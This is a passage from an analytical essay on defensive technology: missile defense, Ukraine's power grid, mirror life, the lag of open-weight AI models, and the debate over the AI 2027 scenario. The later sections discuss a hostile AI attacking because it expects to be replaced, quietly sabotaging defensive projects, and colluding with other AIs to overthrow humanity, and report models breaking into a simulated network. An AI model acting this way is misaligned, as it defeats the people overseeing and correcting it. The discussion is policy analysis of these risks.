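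Supporters of missile defense read the history differently. *Defending America* (Trachtenberg 2025) argues that after the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, it continued to design its defenses against small countries, partly in the hope that Russia and China would become more cooperative. Both countries expanded or modernized their arsenals anyway. This could mean that American restraint achieved little, or that Russia and China were preparing for the larger shield the United States is now trying to build. It is unclear from the record which explanation matters more.

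### The Strategic Defense Initiative

The sharpest dispute over missile defense began in March 1983, when President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Reagan thought it was better to save lives than to avenge them. His Strategic Defense Initiative studied lasers, particle beams and interceptors in orbit. Critics, who called the program "Star Wars", replied that the Soviet Union could defeat any shield more cheaply than the United States could build it, and that the attempt would wreck the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

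In 1985, Paul Nitze, one of Reagan's arms control advisers, set three conditions for deploying a missile defense. It had to work, survive an attack on the defense itself, and be cost-effective at the margin, meaning that adding more defense must cost less than the extra weapons needed to overcome it. If the last condition fails, the attacker can always restore its threat for less than the defender spends, so building the defense starts an arms race that the defender loses.

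Interceptors in orbit still fail Nitze's test. The American Physical Society estimates that one more North Korean missile would cost about $20 million, while extending the shield to match it could cost a thousand times as much. Cheaper satellites and rockets might reduce that ratio tenfold or more, but 100 to 1 would still overwhelmingly favor the attacker. Satellites on predictable paths are easy to attack, so the shield would also struggle to survive. Interceptor drones do much better on Nitze's test because they cost less than the Shaheds they destroy.

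The political scientist Charles Glaser argued in a 1984 article, *Why Even Good Defenses May Be Bad*, that even if missile defenses worked almost perfectly, the world could be more dangerous than one in which both sides are vulnerable. Mutual vulnerability is robust because a country that can already land 1,000 warheads on its rival gains almost nothing from being able to land ten more. If shields stopped everything, gaining the ability to land ten warheads would let one side destroy the other's cities while remaining safe itself. Each side would watch anxiously for such a breakthrough, and neither could be sure its own shield would work, because nobody can test one against a real attack. Governments that no longer feared nuclear retaliation might also be more willing to fight conventional wars.

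Glaser's argument is strongest for defenses that work well but that an opponent could still overcome. It is weaker for a defense that would hold for decades, but no one has proposed a way to build one. It also assumes that a world that depends on threats of mass killing is acceptable in the long run, which Deudney denies.

### Building defenses while cutting arsenals

Other writers thought shields could make sense if arsenals shrank first. The physicist Freeman Dyson, in *Weapons and Hope* (1984), hoped for a world in which defense dominates and countries value protecting themselves above being able to destroy their enemies. He expected to get there through negotiated cuts in nuclear weapons together with non-nuclear defenses. A shield that stops 95 percent of warheads would let through an average of 50 out of 1,000, but only one out of 20. Such a shield would be most useful as insurance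 against a country that had hidden a few bombs.

Alvin Weinberg and Jack Barkenbus proposed making the change gradually through a "defense-protected build-down", in which a country that adds defenses also gives up some of its own missiles. Suppose again that each side has 1,000 warheads. One side builds a shield that can stop 200 of the other's, then retires 200 of its own. Each side can still land 800 on the other, so the shield gives its owner no advantage, and the rival can take the next step.

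The plan answers the objection that a shield looks like preparation for a first strike, but both sides must agree on how well the shield works, which its owner has reasons to understate. They must also let inspectors count their warheads. As the number of warheads falls, a few hidden weapons matter more, which brings back Glaser's problem. Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev nearly agreed to enormous cuts at Reykjavik in 1986, but the talks broke down over whether the United States could test its defenses outside the laboratory. In the nuclear case, better defense therefore depends on the kind of binding mutual restraint that Deudney recommends, and cannot replace it.

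### Finding missiles before anyone launches them

AI may affect the nuclear balance sooner through tracking than through interception. Retaliatory forces survive mainly by hiding, on submarines at sea or on trucks that move between forests and tunnels. AI can search satellite images for trucks and combine faint signals from underwater sensors. If a country could find and destroy a share t of its rival's N warheads, and intercept a share i of the rest, then

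retaliation that gets through = N × (1 − t) × (1 − i)

Tracking missile launchers doesn't help a country that suffers a surprise attack, because the missiles have already left. If the attacker fires N missiles and the country's defenses intercept a fraction i of them, N × (1 − i) get through.

Suppose that N is 100 and AI raises both t and i to 80 percent. A country that strikes first faces 4 warheads in return, while one that waits and is attacked faces 20. If AI raises both shares to 90 percent, the numbers fall to 1 and 10. Both countries are safer than before, but the one that waits now faces ten times as many warheads as the one that strikes first, up from five times. Equal progress in tracking and interception therefore increases the incentive to strike first. In practice, interception is far behind tracking, so the danger could come from tracking alone.

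Missile launchers and submarines are also hard to track, which is reassuring. In the 1991 Gulf War, American and allied aircraft flew about 1,500 missions against Iraq's mobile missile launchers without a confirmed hit. In 2026, Israel and the United States had far better sensors and controlled much of the sky. Yet after weeks of war, the Israeli military still believed that Iran had 1,000 missiles able to reach Israel, according to The New Arab's *How did Israel's air defences perform against Iran's missiles*. Inflatable decoy launchers can fool satellites, just as decoy balloons fool interceptors. A single American missile submarine can carry roughly 90 warheads, so an attacker that found nine out of ten submarines would still lose its cities.

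AI-aided tracking probably threatens retaliatory forces more than AI-aided interception protects cities. A state can track an opponent's forces for months and wait for a good moment to strike, but it has only minutes to intercept incoming missiles and must cope with whatever the attacker sends. Tracking can also do harm even if it works poorly. A government that suspects its submarines can be tracked may put more missiles on alert, or plan to launch them on the first warning of an attack, which would make a false alarm more dangerous.

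Governments could respond by hiding their forces better, which AI can help with. During the Cold War, some arms controllers also proposed areas of ocean where neither side would hunt the other's missile submarines. Such an agreement would protect deterrence by limiting a technology rather than speeding one up, but it would be hard to verify because small underwater drones can now search for submarines.

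## Can infrastructure be made hard to cripple?

Air defenses let some weapons through, and in Ukraine many of these hit power stations and substations. Resilience limits the harm they do there, which a simple formula can measure:

loss = share of service lost × time until it returns

If an attack cuts off 40 percent of a city's electricity for ten days, the city loses the equivalent of four days' supply. If backup plants halved the shortfall and spare parts halved the repair time, the city would lose the equivalent of one day's supply.

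Repair time also matters when the attacks continue. On average,

capacity out of service = capacity damaged per week × weeks to repair it

Suppose attacks disable half a gigawatt (GW) of power plants every week, about half the output of a large nuclear reactor. If repairs take ten weeks, 5 GW are out of service at any time. Cutting repair time to four weeks lowers that to 2 GW, the same reduction as stopping 60 percent of the strikes that now get through.

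The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found little research on how well resilience measures work against AI-related risks. Ukraine's power system provides better evidence about resilience in general, although Russia has attacked it mostly with missiles and drones.

### Ukraine's power system under attack

Ukraine's energy ministry counted 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025, involving 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Energy System Resilience*. Russia knows the Soviet-built grid well and aims at the substations whose loss cuts off the most power.

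Before the invasion, Ukraine had about 38 GW of generating capacity that operators could turn on when needed. The IEA estimates that half of this was lost within a year. Repairs later restored some of it, but *Ukraine's Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead* describes how the winter of 2025–26 undid much of that work.

| When | Available capacity (GW) |
|---|---|
| Before the 2022 invasion | 38 |
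| A year later | 19 |
| After the attacks of spring 2024 | 12 |
| Before the winter of 2025–26 | 17.6 |
| Mid-January 2026 | 11 |
| After that winter | under 10 |

These figures may not all cover the same plants. Because Ukraine restricts official data, *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine* (Carr, Meissner and Mikhnych, 2025) relies largely on news reports and social media.

In mid-January 2026, Ukraine was 7 GW short of its 18 GW electricity demand, and imports from the European Union could cover at most about 2 GW of the shortfall. Households had gone without power for 1,951 hours in 2025, more than a fifth of the year. *Lessons from last winter* (Stubbe, Usenko and Zachmann, 2026) found that outages across Ukraine's regions averaged almost 12 hours on February 8, 2026, but less than two hours a day by about the end of the month. Repairs helped, as did longer days, which reduce demand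 and increase solar output.

Ukraine's national grid never collapsed. Stubbe and colleagues credit both air defenses around the most important substations and crews who often repaired transmission equipment within hours or days. More than 300 energy workers have died since 2022, some of them when Russia struck a site again while crews were repairing it.

### Backups, spare parts and local power

Redundancy means having more than one way to supply the same service. It fails when the backups share a weakness, like the layers of defense in Lohn's model. Troieshchyna, a district of Kyiv with 260,000 residents, depends on one high-voltage substation and one plant for heat and power. AI can help operators reroute electricity around damage. Sensors that measure the weather along a power line let operators safely send 15 to 30 percent more power through it, and AI forecasts could help them plan for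 the extra capacity.

Spare parts shorten repairs if they fit. Lithuania gave Ukraine two large transformers that crews could install immediately, because both countries inherited the same Soviet voltages. Many other donated parts needed extra engineering. New high-voltage transformers take a long time to obtain, and Austria's grid operator has cut its range to four standard designs so that one spare can serve many sites. AI could help crews find damage in drone photographs and decide which repair would reconnect the most people, but they would still need spare transformers to replace the ones they lost.

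Local generation and storage keep some services running when the main grid fails. Buterin favors solar panels and batteries because they support peacetime economic growth as well as resilience. A water utility in Mykolaiv used both to keep its pumps working through a blackout of about 12 hours in January 2026. Its solar panels supplied only about 17 percent of the electricity it needed over 11 winter days, so the batteries mostly stored power from the grid between outages. At the utility's rate of electricity use over those days, a full battery would last a little over a day.

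The IEA reports that attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralized generating capacity but only 7 percent of its distributed capacity, which consists of small plants spread across many sites. Small plants are harder to find and quicker to repair. But the comparison probably overstates their advantage, because Russia has had less reason to attack them while big plants supply most of the power.

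A direct hit from one ballistic missile can flatten a whole power station, according to IntelliNews' *Russia will try and destroy the rest of Ukraine's power generation capacity*. Suppose 500 plants of 2 megawatts each replaced a 1,000-megawatt station. If air defenses stopped 90 percent of drones and one hit disabled a plant, Russia would need about 5,000 drones to disable all 500. That is a tenth of the number it used against Ukrainian energy infrastructure in 2025, so dispersal would make the attack far more expensive but still possible.

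AI contributes most by coordinating thousands of small plants and batteries. The IEA says software using AI and real-time data became essential for balancing Ukraine's grid as it grew more dispersed. But every connected battery or solar panel gives hackers another way in. If one program controls them all, a flaw in it could disable them all at once. Slow repair of software flaws would therefore weaken the grid as well.

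Infrastructure is harder to cripple when people can run it by hand. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in 2015, crews drove to the substations and closed the switches manually, restoring service within hours. AI adds little here, and it could do harm if operators come to rely on it and forget how to work without it. Bengio and colleagues list designs that let people keep critical functions going when AI systems fail.

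### The winter of 2026–27

Ukraine entered its fifth winter of attacks with much of this work unfinished. Regional resilience plans were only 47 percent complete at the start of September (Helme, *Russia keeps striking Ukraine's energy system*, 2026). In October a study found that about 89 percent of communities lacked the solar power and storage they needed, and more than 60 percent needed backup heating (The New Voice of Ukraine, *Ukraine has generators, but communities remain unprepared for winter*, 2026).

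Renewable capacity had grown by about 16 percent by mid-year, but solar panels produce little in November and nothing at night. Bondarenko (2026), summarizing an article in *Foreign Policy*, reports that Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, the former head of the national grid company, calls the distributed generation program a failure in practice. She puts the cost of a resilient system at about $6.3 billion, while international partners have provided 2.4 billion euros since 2022.

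She also writes that no hospital can run independently for even a few hours. The IEA describes a hospital in Zhytomyr whose solar panels and batteries run its intensive care and surgical departments for several hours. Both claims could be true, since keeping two departments open is much easier than running and heating a whole hospital.

Russia has also adapted by concentrating its strikes on one region at a time, which makes it harder to bring in electricity from elsewhere, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua (2026). Experts there forecast a winter shortage of 2.57 to 6 GW, and high prices limit imports. On October 19, President Zelenskyy said that one night of attacks had left at least 550,000 families without power (Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine races to secure energy supplies ahead of winter*).

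### Satellites and the company that owns them

An hour before the 2022 invasion, a cyberattack disabled modems that connected Ukrainian users to the satellite company Viasat. It also cut off a German energy company's remote monitoring of more than 5,800 wind turbines. Ukraine's government asked Elon Musk for help two days later, and his company SpaceX switched on its Starlink internet service there within hours.

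Starlink is a good example of dispersed communications. It uses thousands of satellites, so losing a few hardly matters, and its small ground terminals can run on a generator or a car battery. Hospitals, power companies and soldiers came to depend on it. Software can reroute traffic when a link fails, and AI may improve this rerouting and help the network cope with jamming.

Although the satellites are dispersed, one company controls them. In September 2022, Musk refused to extend coverage to Russian-occupied Crimea for a Ukrainian attack on Russia's fleet, saying this would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a shutdown that disrupted a Ukrainian offensive that autumn, which SpaceX disputed. In July 2025, a software failure at the company took the network down worldwide for about two and a half hours, including along the Ukrainian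 front.

SpaceX's control of Starlink has also helped Ukraine. In early 2026, the company blocked unregistered terminals after Russian forces had begun using Starlink to guide drones. But if one company can cut off an army's communications, the country has made itself somewhat less vulnerable to its enemy by depending on a supplier, as Ukraine has also done with American Patriot interceptors. A second network would reduce this dependence, though few states can afford to build one.

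### How prepared do other countries feel?

Few countries' infrastructure has been tested as Ukraine's has. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of 409 people in 57 countries from the World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2025*. In Europe and North America, 15 percent of respondents lacked confidence in their country's ability to respond to a major cyberattack on critical infrastructure, compared with 36 percent in Africa and 42 percent in Latin America.

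The survey measures confidence, which can be misplaced. Ukraine's prewar plans covered single failures and short outages, and proved inadequate against sustained attacks. The sample is also small, with about seven people per country. If a region had 40 respondents, chance alone could move a result of 42 percent by about 15 points in either direction. The regional gap is a reason to look more closely at where help is needed, but it can't be used to rank countries or determine whether any has enough transformers to survive a missile attack.

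### Feeding people without sunlight

The hardest test of resilience would be a nuclear war whose smoke dimmed the sun for years. A large volcanic eruption or an asteroid impact could have a similar effect. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a war between the United States and Russia could put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere and starve more than 5 billion people within about two years. They assumed that international food trade would stop and farmers would not switch to hardier crops or new kinds of food.

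Other researchers have studied what people could eat if they did adapt. Florian Jehn and colleagues calculated in 2024 that seaweed would still grow in tropical oceans after such a war. They estimated that within 9 to 14 months, farms could produce the equivalent of 45 percent of the world's food demand, counting seaweed used for animal feed and fuel. The main limit was how fast people could build the farms. Morgan Rivers and colleagues studied a combination of seaweed, greenhouses, relocated crops, sugar made from wood, and protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. They found that these measures, along with rationing and continued trade, could greatly reduce the famine.

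Trade matters because harvests would fail unevenly. Suppose half the world's people live in countries that can grow 150 percent of the food they need, and the other half in countries that can grow 50 percent. There is enough for everyone if the first group exports its surplus, but otherwise a quarter of the world's people have no food. Governments have stopped exports in much milder crises. In 2007 and 2008, India, Vietnam and others restricted rice exports although harvests were good, and the world price roughly tripled.

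The favorable estimates also assume that enough factories, ports and power plants survive outside the countries at war, and that people start building quickly. The size of the danger is uncertain too. Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory found in 2018 that a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would send much less soot into the upper atmosphere than earlier studies had assumed, but other climate scientists dispute this.

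Even so, food resilience could reduce the harm from a nuclear war more than any missile shield now in prospect. Xia and colleagues put the direct deaths from the same war at 360 million, about 5 percent of the world population figure they used. Bostrom's threshold for the devastation of civilization is 15 percent. Preventing the whole famine would keep the death toll below that threshold, though the collapse in economic output might still meet his economic test.

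### Does resilience make anarchy safer?

Spare parts and backup generators seldom aggravate the security dilemma, but preparations for surviving a nuclear war can. In the 1970s, some American strategists took Soviet shelters and evacuation plans as evidence that Soviet leaders thought they could fight and win one. Food stockpiles could cause similar suspicion if only one side had them, because fear of ruined harvests at home is one reason not to launch a large nuclear attack.

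Countries under attack may also want more than resilience. The first of the ten measures that Stubbe and colleagues recommend for Ukraine's power system combines air defense with long-range missiles for destroying Russian factories, airbases and launch sites. They say this is outside their expertise but that everyone they consulted called it a top priority. Ukrainians want these missiles because repairs do not reduce Russia's ability to attack again.

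Even so, resilience may keep anarchy tolerable when the target can recover between attacks. Ukraine has kept functioning as an independent state despite attacks that left many of its people without heat in freezing weather, so resilience can help a state survive without protecting everyone who lives there nearly as well.

Ukraine did this with help from other countries. It imports electricity through a grid it shares with the European Union, and much of its equipment came from abroad. The IEA recommends that countries agree in advance on what each must provide in an emergency and who will pay, because improvising such help can delay repairs for months.

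## What if one weapon has no defense, or one power is far ahead?

Ukraine could keep repairing its power grid because no single strike destroyed the country. Some weapons might leave nobody able to recover, and a state or an AI with far better technology might win before others could adapt. Either could make defensive acceleration fail, even if defenses work well against most other threats.

### The weakest link

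Some critics argue that defenders must be able to stop every weapon that could ruin civilization, while an attacker needs only one that defenders cannot stop. A defense against one weapon may not work against another. For example, secure networks do not stop a virus from spreading between people, and clean air does not stop a missile. If AI makes it cheap to build a weapon that defenders cannot stop, giving many people AI to protect themselves also gives the weapon to the few who would use it.

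Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 percent from engineered pathogens, 0.1 percent from cyberattacks and 0.1 percent from drones, or about 1.2 percent in all. Perfect software and perfect air defense together would lower the total only to 1 percent, while halving the risk from pathogens would lower it to 0.7 percent.

Vitalik Buterin told 80,000 Hours that defenders' advantages in some domains can compensate for attackers' advantages in others. Cannons made castles useless, for example, but he thinks it is unclear whether physical warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. One objection is that good cybersecurity does not make up for poor biodefense. Physical warfare is also a strange example, because nuclear weapons give attackers an enormous advantage in it.

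A strong defense in one domain can make up for a weak defense in another if the attacker has to win in both. An invading army must usually disable the defender's radar, control the air and hold the ground. If each step has a 50 percent chance of success, the invasion succeeds 12.5 percent of the time. Cutting the chance of any one step to 1 percent cuts the total to 0.25 percent. But suppose an attacker has three weapons, each with a 50 percent chance of working, and any one of them would be enough to cause a catastrophe. At least one works 87.5 percent of the time, and cutting one weapon's chance to 1 percent lowers this only to 75 percent. Buterin's reply therefore works for conquest, but not for weapons that could each cause a catastrophe alone.

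A weapon takes several steps to make and use. Someone who wants to release a pathogen first needs expertise, materials and equipment, so people may be able to prevent an attack even if they cannot cure the disease. A weapon completely lacks a defense only if nobody can block any of these steps. But blocking the early steps means watching and restricting people, which Buterin wants to rely on as little as possible.

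The critics also claim that as threats and attackers multiply, defense spending must grow exponentially, while attackers' costs grow only linearly. They point out that releasing two pandemics at once is much cheaper than preparing for several.

The claim that defense costs grow exponentially with the number of threats is mostly wrong. If each threat needs its own $5 billion defense, 20 threats cost $100 billion and the next adds another $5 billion, so costs grow in proportion to the number of threats. Costs would grow exponentially if every combination of threats needed separate preparation, because ten threats can combine in 1,023 ways and each new threat roughly doubles that number. But an air filter that removes one virus also removes two released together, so that combination needs no separate preparation. More attackers do not necessarily make costs grow exponentially either. In Lohn's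 model of independent layers, defenders need only one more layer each time the number of attempts grows tenfold.

The critics are right that the defender has to pay for every defense and the attacker for only one weapon. Rich countries could afford defenses against many threats, but no amount of spending would stop a weapon that has no defense. The critics' case depends on whether such a weapon exists, which is also the question behind Bostrom's urn. If each new kind of weapon had a 5 percent chance of being unstoppable, the chance of at least one would be 40 percent after ten kinds and 92 percent after fifty.

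### Mirror life

Mirror life is a leading candidate for a weapon without a defense. Many of the molecules in living things can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins mainly from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) suggests that scientists might be able to in 10 to 30 years.

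The immune system recognizes microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, and a mirror microbe's molecules would have the wrong shapes, as a left hand does for a right glove. *Microbial Primer* explains that the body's first line of defense might fail to detect or clear mirror bacteria. The part of the immune system that makes antibodies is more flexible. In *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, scientists cite an experimental vaccine that produced antibodies against a substance made of mirror-form amino acids. They conclude that the body would have some defense, but that relying on this weak response would be unwise.

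Medicine might not provide an adequate defense against mirror bacteria. The simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* suggest that existing antibiotics would attach less well to them. Natural predators might also be unable to digest them, so they could spread through soil and water. Air filters would then protect people inside buildings but not the farms that feed them. These are predictions, since there is no mirror bacterium to test.

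CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* reports that a group of 38 scientists raised the alarm about mirror organisms and that researchers in many countries have since taken up the subject. Some scientists want to ban or heavily restrict research that leads toward such organisms, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that almost everyone agrees making one is a very bad idea, but *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) says that preventing it is harder than one might think. Any ban would have to leave room for work on individual mirror molecules, which may lead to better medicines.

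People can also prepare defenses before the threat exists. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* proposes an optical test that could reveal mirror organisms. Combining such defenses with limits on research is differential technological development in its original form.

Buterin's case for biodefense does not cover mirror life. He argues that mirror life could not give an attacker a sudden and complete victory, and that it is easier to see how people could defend themselves against it, but he does not describe that defense. A slow spread would give people time to respond, but this would help only if they had a defense that works.

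Restraint is therefore the best protection available, and it becomes less reliable as more people become able to make a mirror organism. If ten laboratories could make one and each had a 0.1 percent chance of doing so in a year, the yearly risk would be about 1 percent. With a thousand laboratories, it would be 63 percent. A ban would also have to cover every country with a capable laboratory, because a mirror bacterium released in one country would not stay there.

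### Would a monopoly be safer?

Some people conclude from the weakest-link argument that powerful AI should pass through a central authority before anyone else may use it. In one version, the American and Chinese governments take over the leading AI projects and stop others from building rivals. The public gets only AI that cannot help make weapons. To enforce this, the two governments would need a lasting military advantage over the rest of the world.

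Supporters of this plan think most people might still live well under it. AI could make goods so cheap that a few generous leaders could support everyone with a tiny share of their wealth. Less generous leaders could not easily remove the generous ones if each leader held weapons able to do terrible damage, just as the United States does not overthrow the government of North Korea.

This would make billions of people depend on the generosity of rulers they could not remove, and some rulers want obedience as well as wealth. A few people who deter one another would still hold the unstoppable weapons. Buterin adds that if a hegemon's own AI turned out to have harmful goals, no one else would be able to respond.

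A monopoly would also be hard to enforce. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons has taken an inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and military confrontation. Those controls were workable partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to produce.

AI has no such lasting bottleneck. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking until the traces in ordinary soil were enough. Inspectors would have to watch everyone who owned a large plot of land, and would still miss some. She says the cost of a fixed level of AI ability falls in much the same way. Within a couple of years, work that once needed one of the world's best computing clusters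 can often run on a good gaming computer.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner would use the delay to prepare. She calls the period between a dangerous ability's first appearance in the most advanced AI and its wide spread an adaptation buffer. Good forecasts can start the preparation even earlier, so roughly

time to prepare = warning before the ability appears + time until it is widely available

If tests show that an AI ability is three months away, and anyone can obtain it five months after it appears, defenders have eight months in which they could train power company staff, stockpile respirators or expand disease monitoring. Toner favors lengthening this period through better forecasts and short delays before developers release powerful models to everyone. She opposes trying to restrict access to the ability permanently.

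The release of an open-weight model is a reasonable marker for wide availability, because anyone can download, run and modify the model, including by removing its safeguards. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, looked up when a closed model first reached each open model's score. By this measure, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

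Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gave an average lag of four months for early 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found 4.4 months when it compared the length of tasks that models can complete. But *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen.

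Open models' lag behind closed models in hacking ability matters more for defenders than their average lag. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the hacking lag at six to seven months. Britain's AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Raschka notes that companies may reach a given score earlier with models they keep private, so these figures may understate how long an ability has existed. That extra time helps defenders only if the company warns them or lets them use the model. The figures may also overstate the buffer, since a spy could steal a closed model or a criminal could trick one into helping.

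A lag of four months is about 120 days, which is short compared with the time that many defenses have taken.

| Defense | Time |
|---|---|
| PHP repair, from first report to release | 71 days |
| Vaccine against a new disease, the current target | 100 days |
| Covid vaccine, from genetic sequence to American authorization | about 340 days |
| 200 replacement THAAD interceptors, at the purchase rate planned for 2026 | over 6 years |

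The time needed for the PHP repair falls within the buffer, but many servers may never get the repair. The vaccine target also falls within the buffer, but scientists cannot start on a vaccine for an unknown pathogen until somebody finds it. Before an attack, the buffer is useful mainly for general preparation, such as building vaccine factories and installing filters. A government would need years to put filters in its schools and offices, so it would have to start well before the dangerous ability appeared.

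Software fixes can even help attackers during the buffer. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of about $1,000 per attack. The fixes were already public because Firefox's developers work in the open. Publishing a fix before shipping it was fairly safe when few people could work backward from it to the flaw, but developers now also have to close the gap between publishing and shipping.

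In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) considered whether he had underestimated the danger, after a month in which PHP and other widely used software needed urgent repairs. He sees the strain on emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, because more people are repairing software. But he expects the rise in newly found flaws to take a long time to level off.

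Toner does not promise that her strategy will succeed. She is pessimistic about humanity's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. Her argument also covers only people who misuse AI, not AI that acts against people.

### A long buffer is also a long lead

The buffer could change quickly if AI takes over more of the work of developing AI. Epoch AI equates the four-month lag with 8 points on its index of AI ability, so the best closed models were gaining about 2 points a month. If everyone progressed twice as fast and the gap stayed at 8 points, the lag would fall to two months. If only the leaders doubled their pace, the gap would grow to 32 points after a year, and the followers, at their old speed, would need 16 months to reach the level the leaders had by then.

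Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, ask whether automated research would let people deploy defenses before harmful uses spread. They warn that institutions already take years to understand and respond to a new technology, and may not speed up when AI progress does. But faster progress could also push governments to act sooner.

Toner favors a longer lag because it gives hospitals and software companies more time to prepare before criminals catch up. But a longer lag also gives the leading company or state more power over everyone else. Buterin thinks defense is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead, so he wants AI to spread enough to maintain a balance of power. Leading companies and states could reduce this conflict by sharing finished defenses, such as software patches and vaccines, before they share the models that produced them. That would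 protect other countries from criminals, but not from the leading company or state.

### The argument over AI 2027

In the scenario *AI 2027*, the fictional American company OpenBrain wins the race to build superhuman AI, wrongly believing that its AI shares human goals. The AI cooperates with its Chinese counterpart, gains control of factories and armies, and kills nearly everyone in 2030. Buterin objects that the leading AI gains almost unlimited powers while everyone else's defenses stay much as they are. Yet people in the scenario cure cancer and aging by 2029. He argues that if one side gains such powers, others should gain many of them too.

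His argument that a likely partial failure would deter a powerful AI depends on how much the AI has to lose. Suppose its current position is worth 90, complete victory is worth 100, and any failure leaves it with nothing. It gains from attacking only if its chance of victory is above 90 percent. But if it expects its developers to replace it soon, its position might be worth only 20, and a chance above 20 percent would be enough. Partial defenses are therefore much less likely to deter an AI that expects to be replaced soon than one that is content to wait.

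Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) that Buterin had overlooked who would build the defenses. Kokotajlo agrees that a friendly AI of similar ability could prepare for a biological attack and foil it, but in his scenario nobody has learned to make a friendly one. By 2028 the leading companies have absorbed or crushed their competitors, so the new medicines and security tools come from the same systems that people need protection against. Buterin wants individuals to have their own AI to help them resist manipulation, but it would be no use if it were not loyal to them.

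In the discussion below Kokotajlo's post, Abram Demski adds that a hostile AI could fail to produce any defense that would hinder it, or produce a poor version. He doubts that more companies would be enough, because they would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data.

Tom Davidson thinks sabotage would be risky for the AI. A company could ask its AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own list. If the AI left out an excellent idea, the company would have evidence against it and could retrain it. Kokotajlo replies that the AI could run many impressive projects and neglect only the few that threatened it, and that people would disagree about whether the neglect proved anything.

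Davidson's test would catch an omitted idea only if the experts had already thought of it. Simple defenses offer some further protection, because people can check them without trusting the AI that designed them. For example, a laboratory can measure how many particles a filter stops, but it would be much harder to confirm that a complicated security program had no hidden weakness.

Lukas Finnveden expects that several hostile AIs might work together to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Davidson replies that one of them could do better by exposing the others to humans, who can offer rewards backed by law. Finnveden accepts that such bargains are worth trying but doubts they would reliably work with AIs far smarter than people.

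Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had not yet read Buterin's essay, attacked the more general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of the delusions that chatbots were already encouraging. He also noted that even after Covid, governments neither shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous nor invested heavily in fast defenses. These examples are good evidence that people may not build defenses in time, and the small number of buildings with good air filters suggests the same. The examples do not show that defense is technically impossible.

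### What is a six-month lead worth?

Kokotajlo fears that friendly AIs six months behind a hostile one would lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the leader, but he expects the extra work of making an AI trustworthy to take a company longer than that. Davidson thinks a six-month delay would be fine, because even a very capable AI would need years to build physical infrastructure on a large scale.

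The follower can defend itself in time if

lead + time to build the defense < time the leader needs to prepare its attack

Suppose the leader needs 36 months to build factories and an army of robots. A follower that starts six months later and needs 24 months to build its defenses will finish in month 30, six months before the leader is ready. But if the leader can attack through existing computer networks within a month, the follower won't yet have the AI it needs to respond. Davidson's point is therefore strong when an attack requires new industry, while Kokotajlo's is strong when existing infrastructure is enough.

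A lead of a few months also matters more when progress is faster. Mozilla estimates that the length of tasks the best closed models can complete doubles every 5.5 months, so a model six months ahead can complete tasks about 2.1 times as long. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, the same lead would let it complete tasks 64 times as long.

Small differences between models can already determine whether an AI succeeds at a particular task. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both GPT-6 models broke into it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a real power company may differ from the simulation. Still, a defender who tested the network only with the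 older model would have wrongly concluded that it was safe from AI.

A growing lead can cause trouble between states even if no attack comes. A government that expects to fall permanently behind has a reason to sabotage the leader's data centers while it still can. Knowing this, the leader has a reason to hide its progress and guard it with force. Better air filters and power grids would not remove either reason.

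Kokotajlo also concedes some of Buterin's points. He thinks a real conflict would probably be messier than the quick victory in his scenario, but France would still face an army of robots even if nobody could hack its power grid. He agrees that it is dangerous to rely on building one dominant AI and hoping it is friendly. But he thinks the world's most powerful AIs must be trustworthy, because defenses alone would not be enough against them.

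Kokotajlo therefore wants countries to jointly govern the development of the most powerful AI, which he believes could work even where attackers have the advantage. He compares this to the United Nations Security Council, which has authority over states without being a single ruler. Noah Weinberger, a political science student, replied that the council is a discouraging model. Its five permanent members, including the United States and China, can veto whatever they think threatens them or their allies.

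## If defense keeps up, does the pressure toward union go away?

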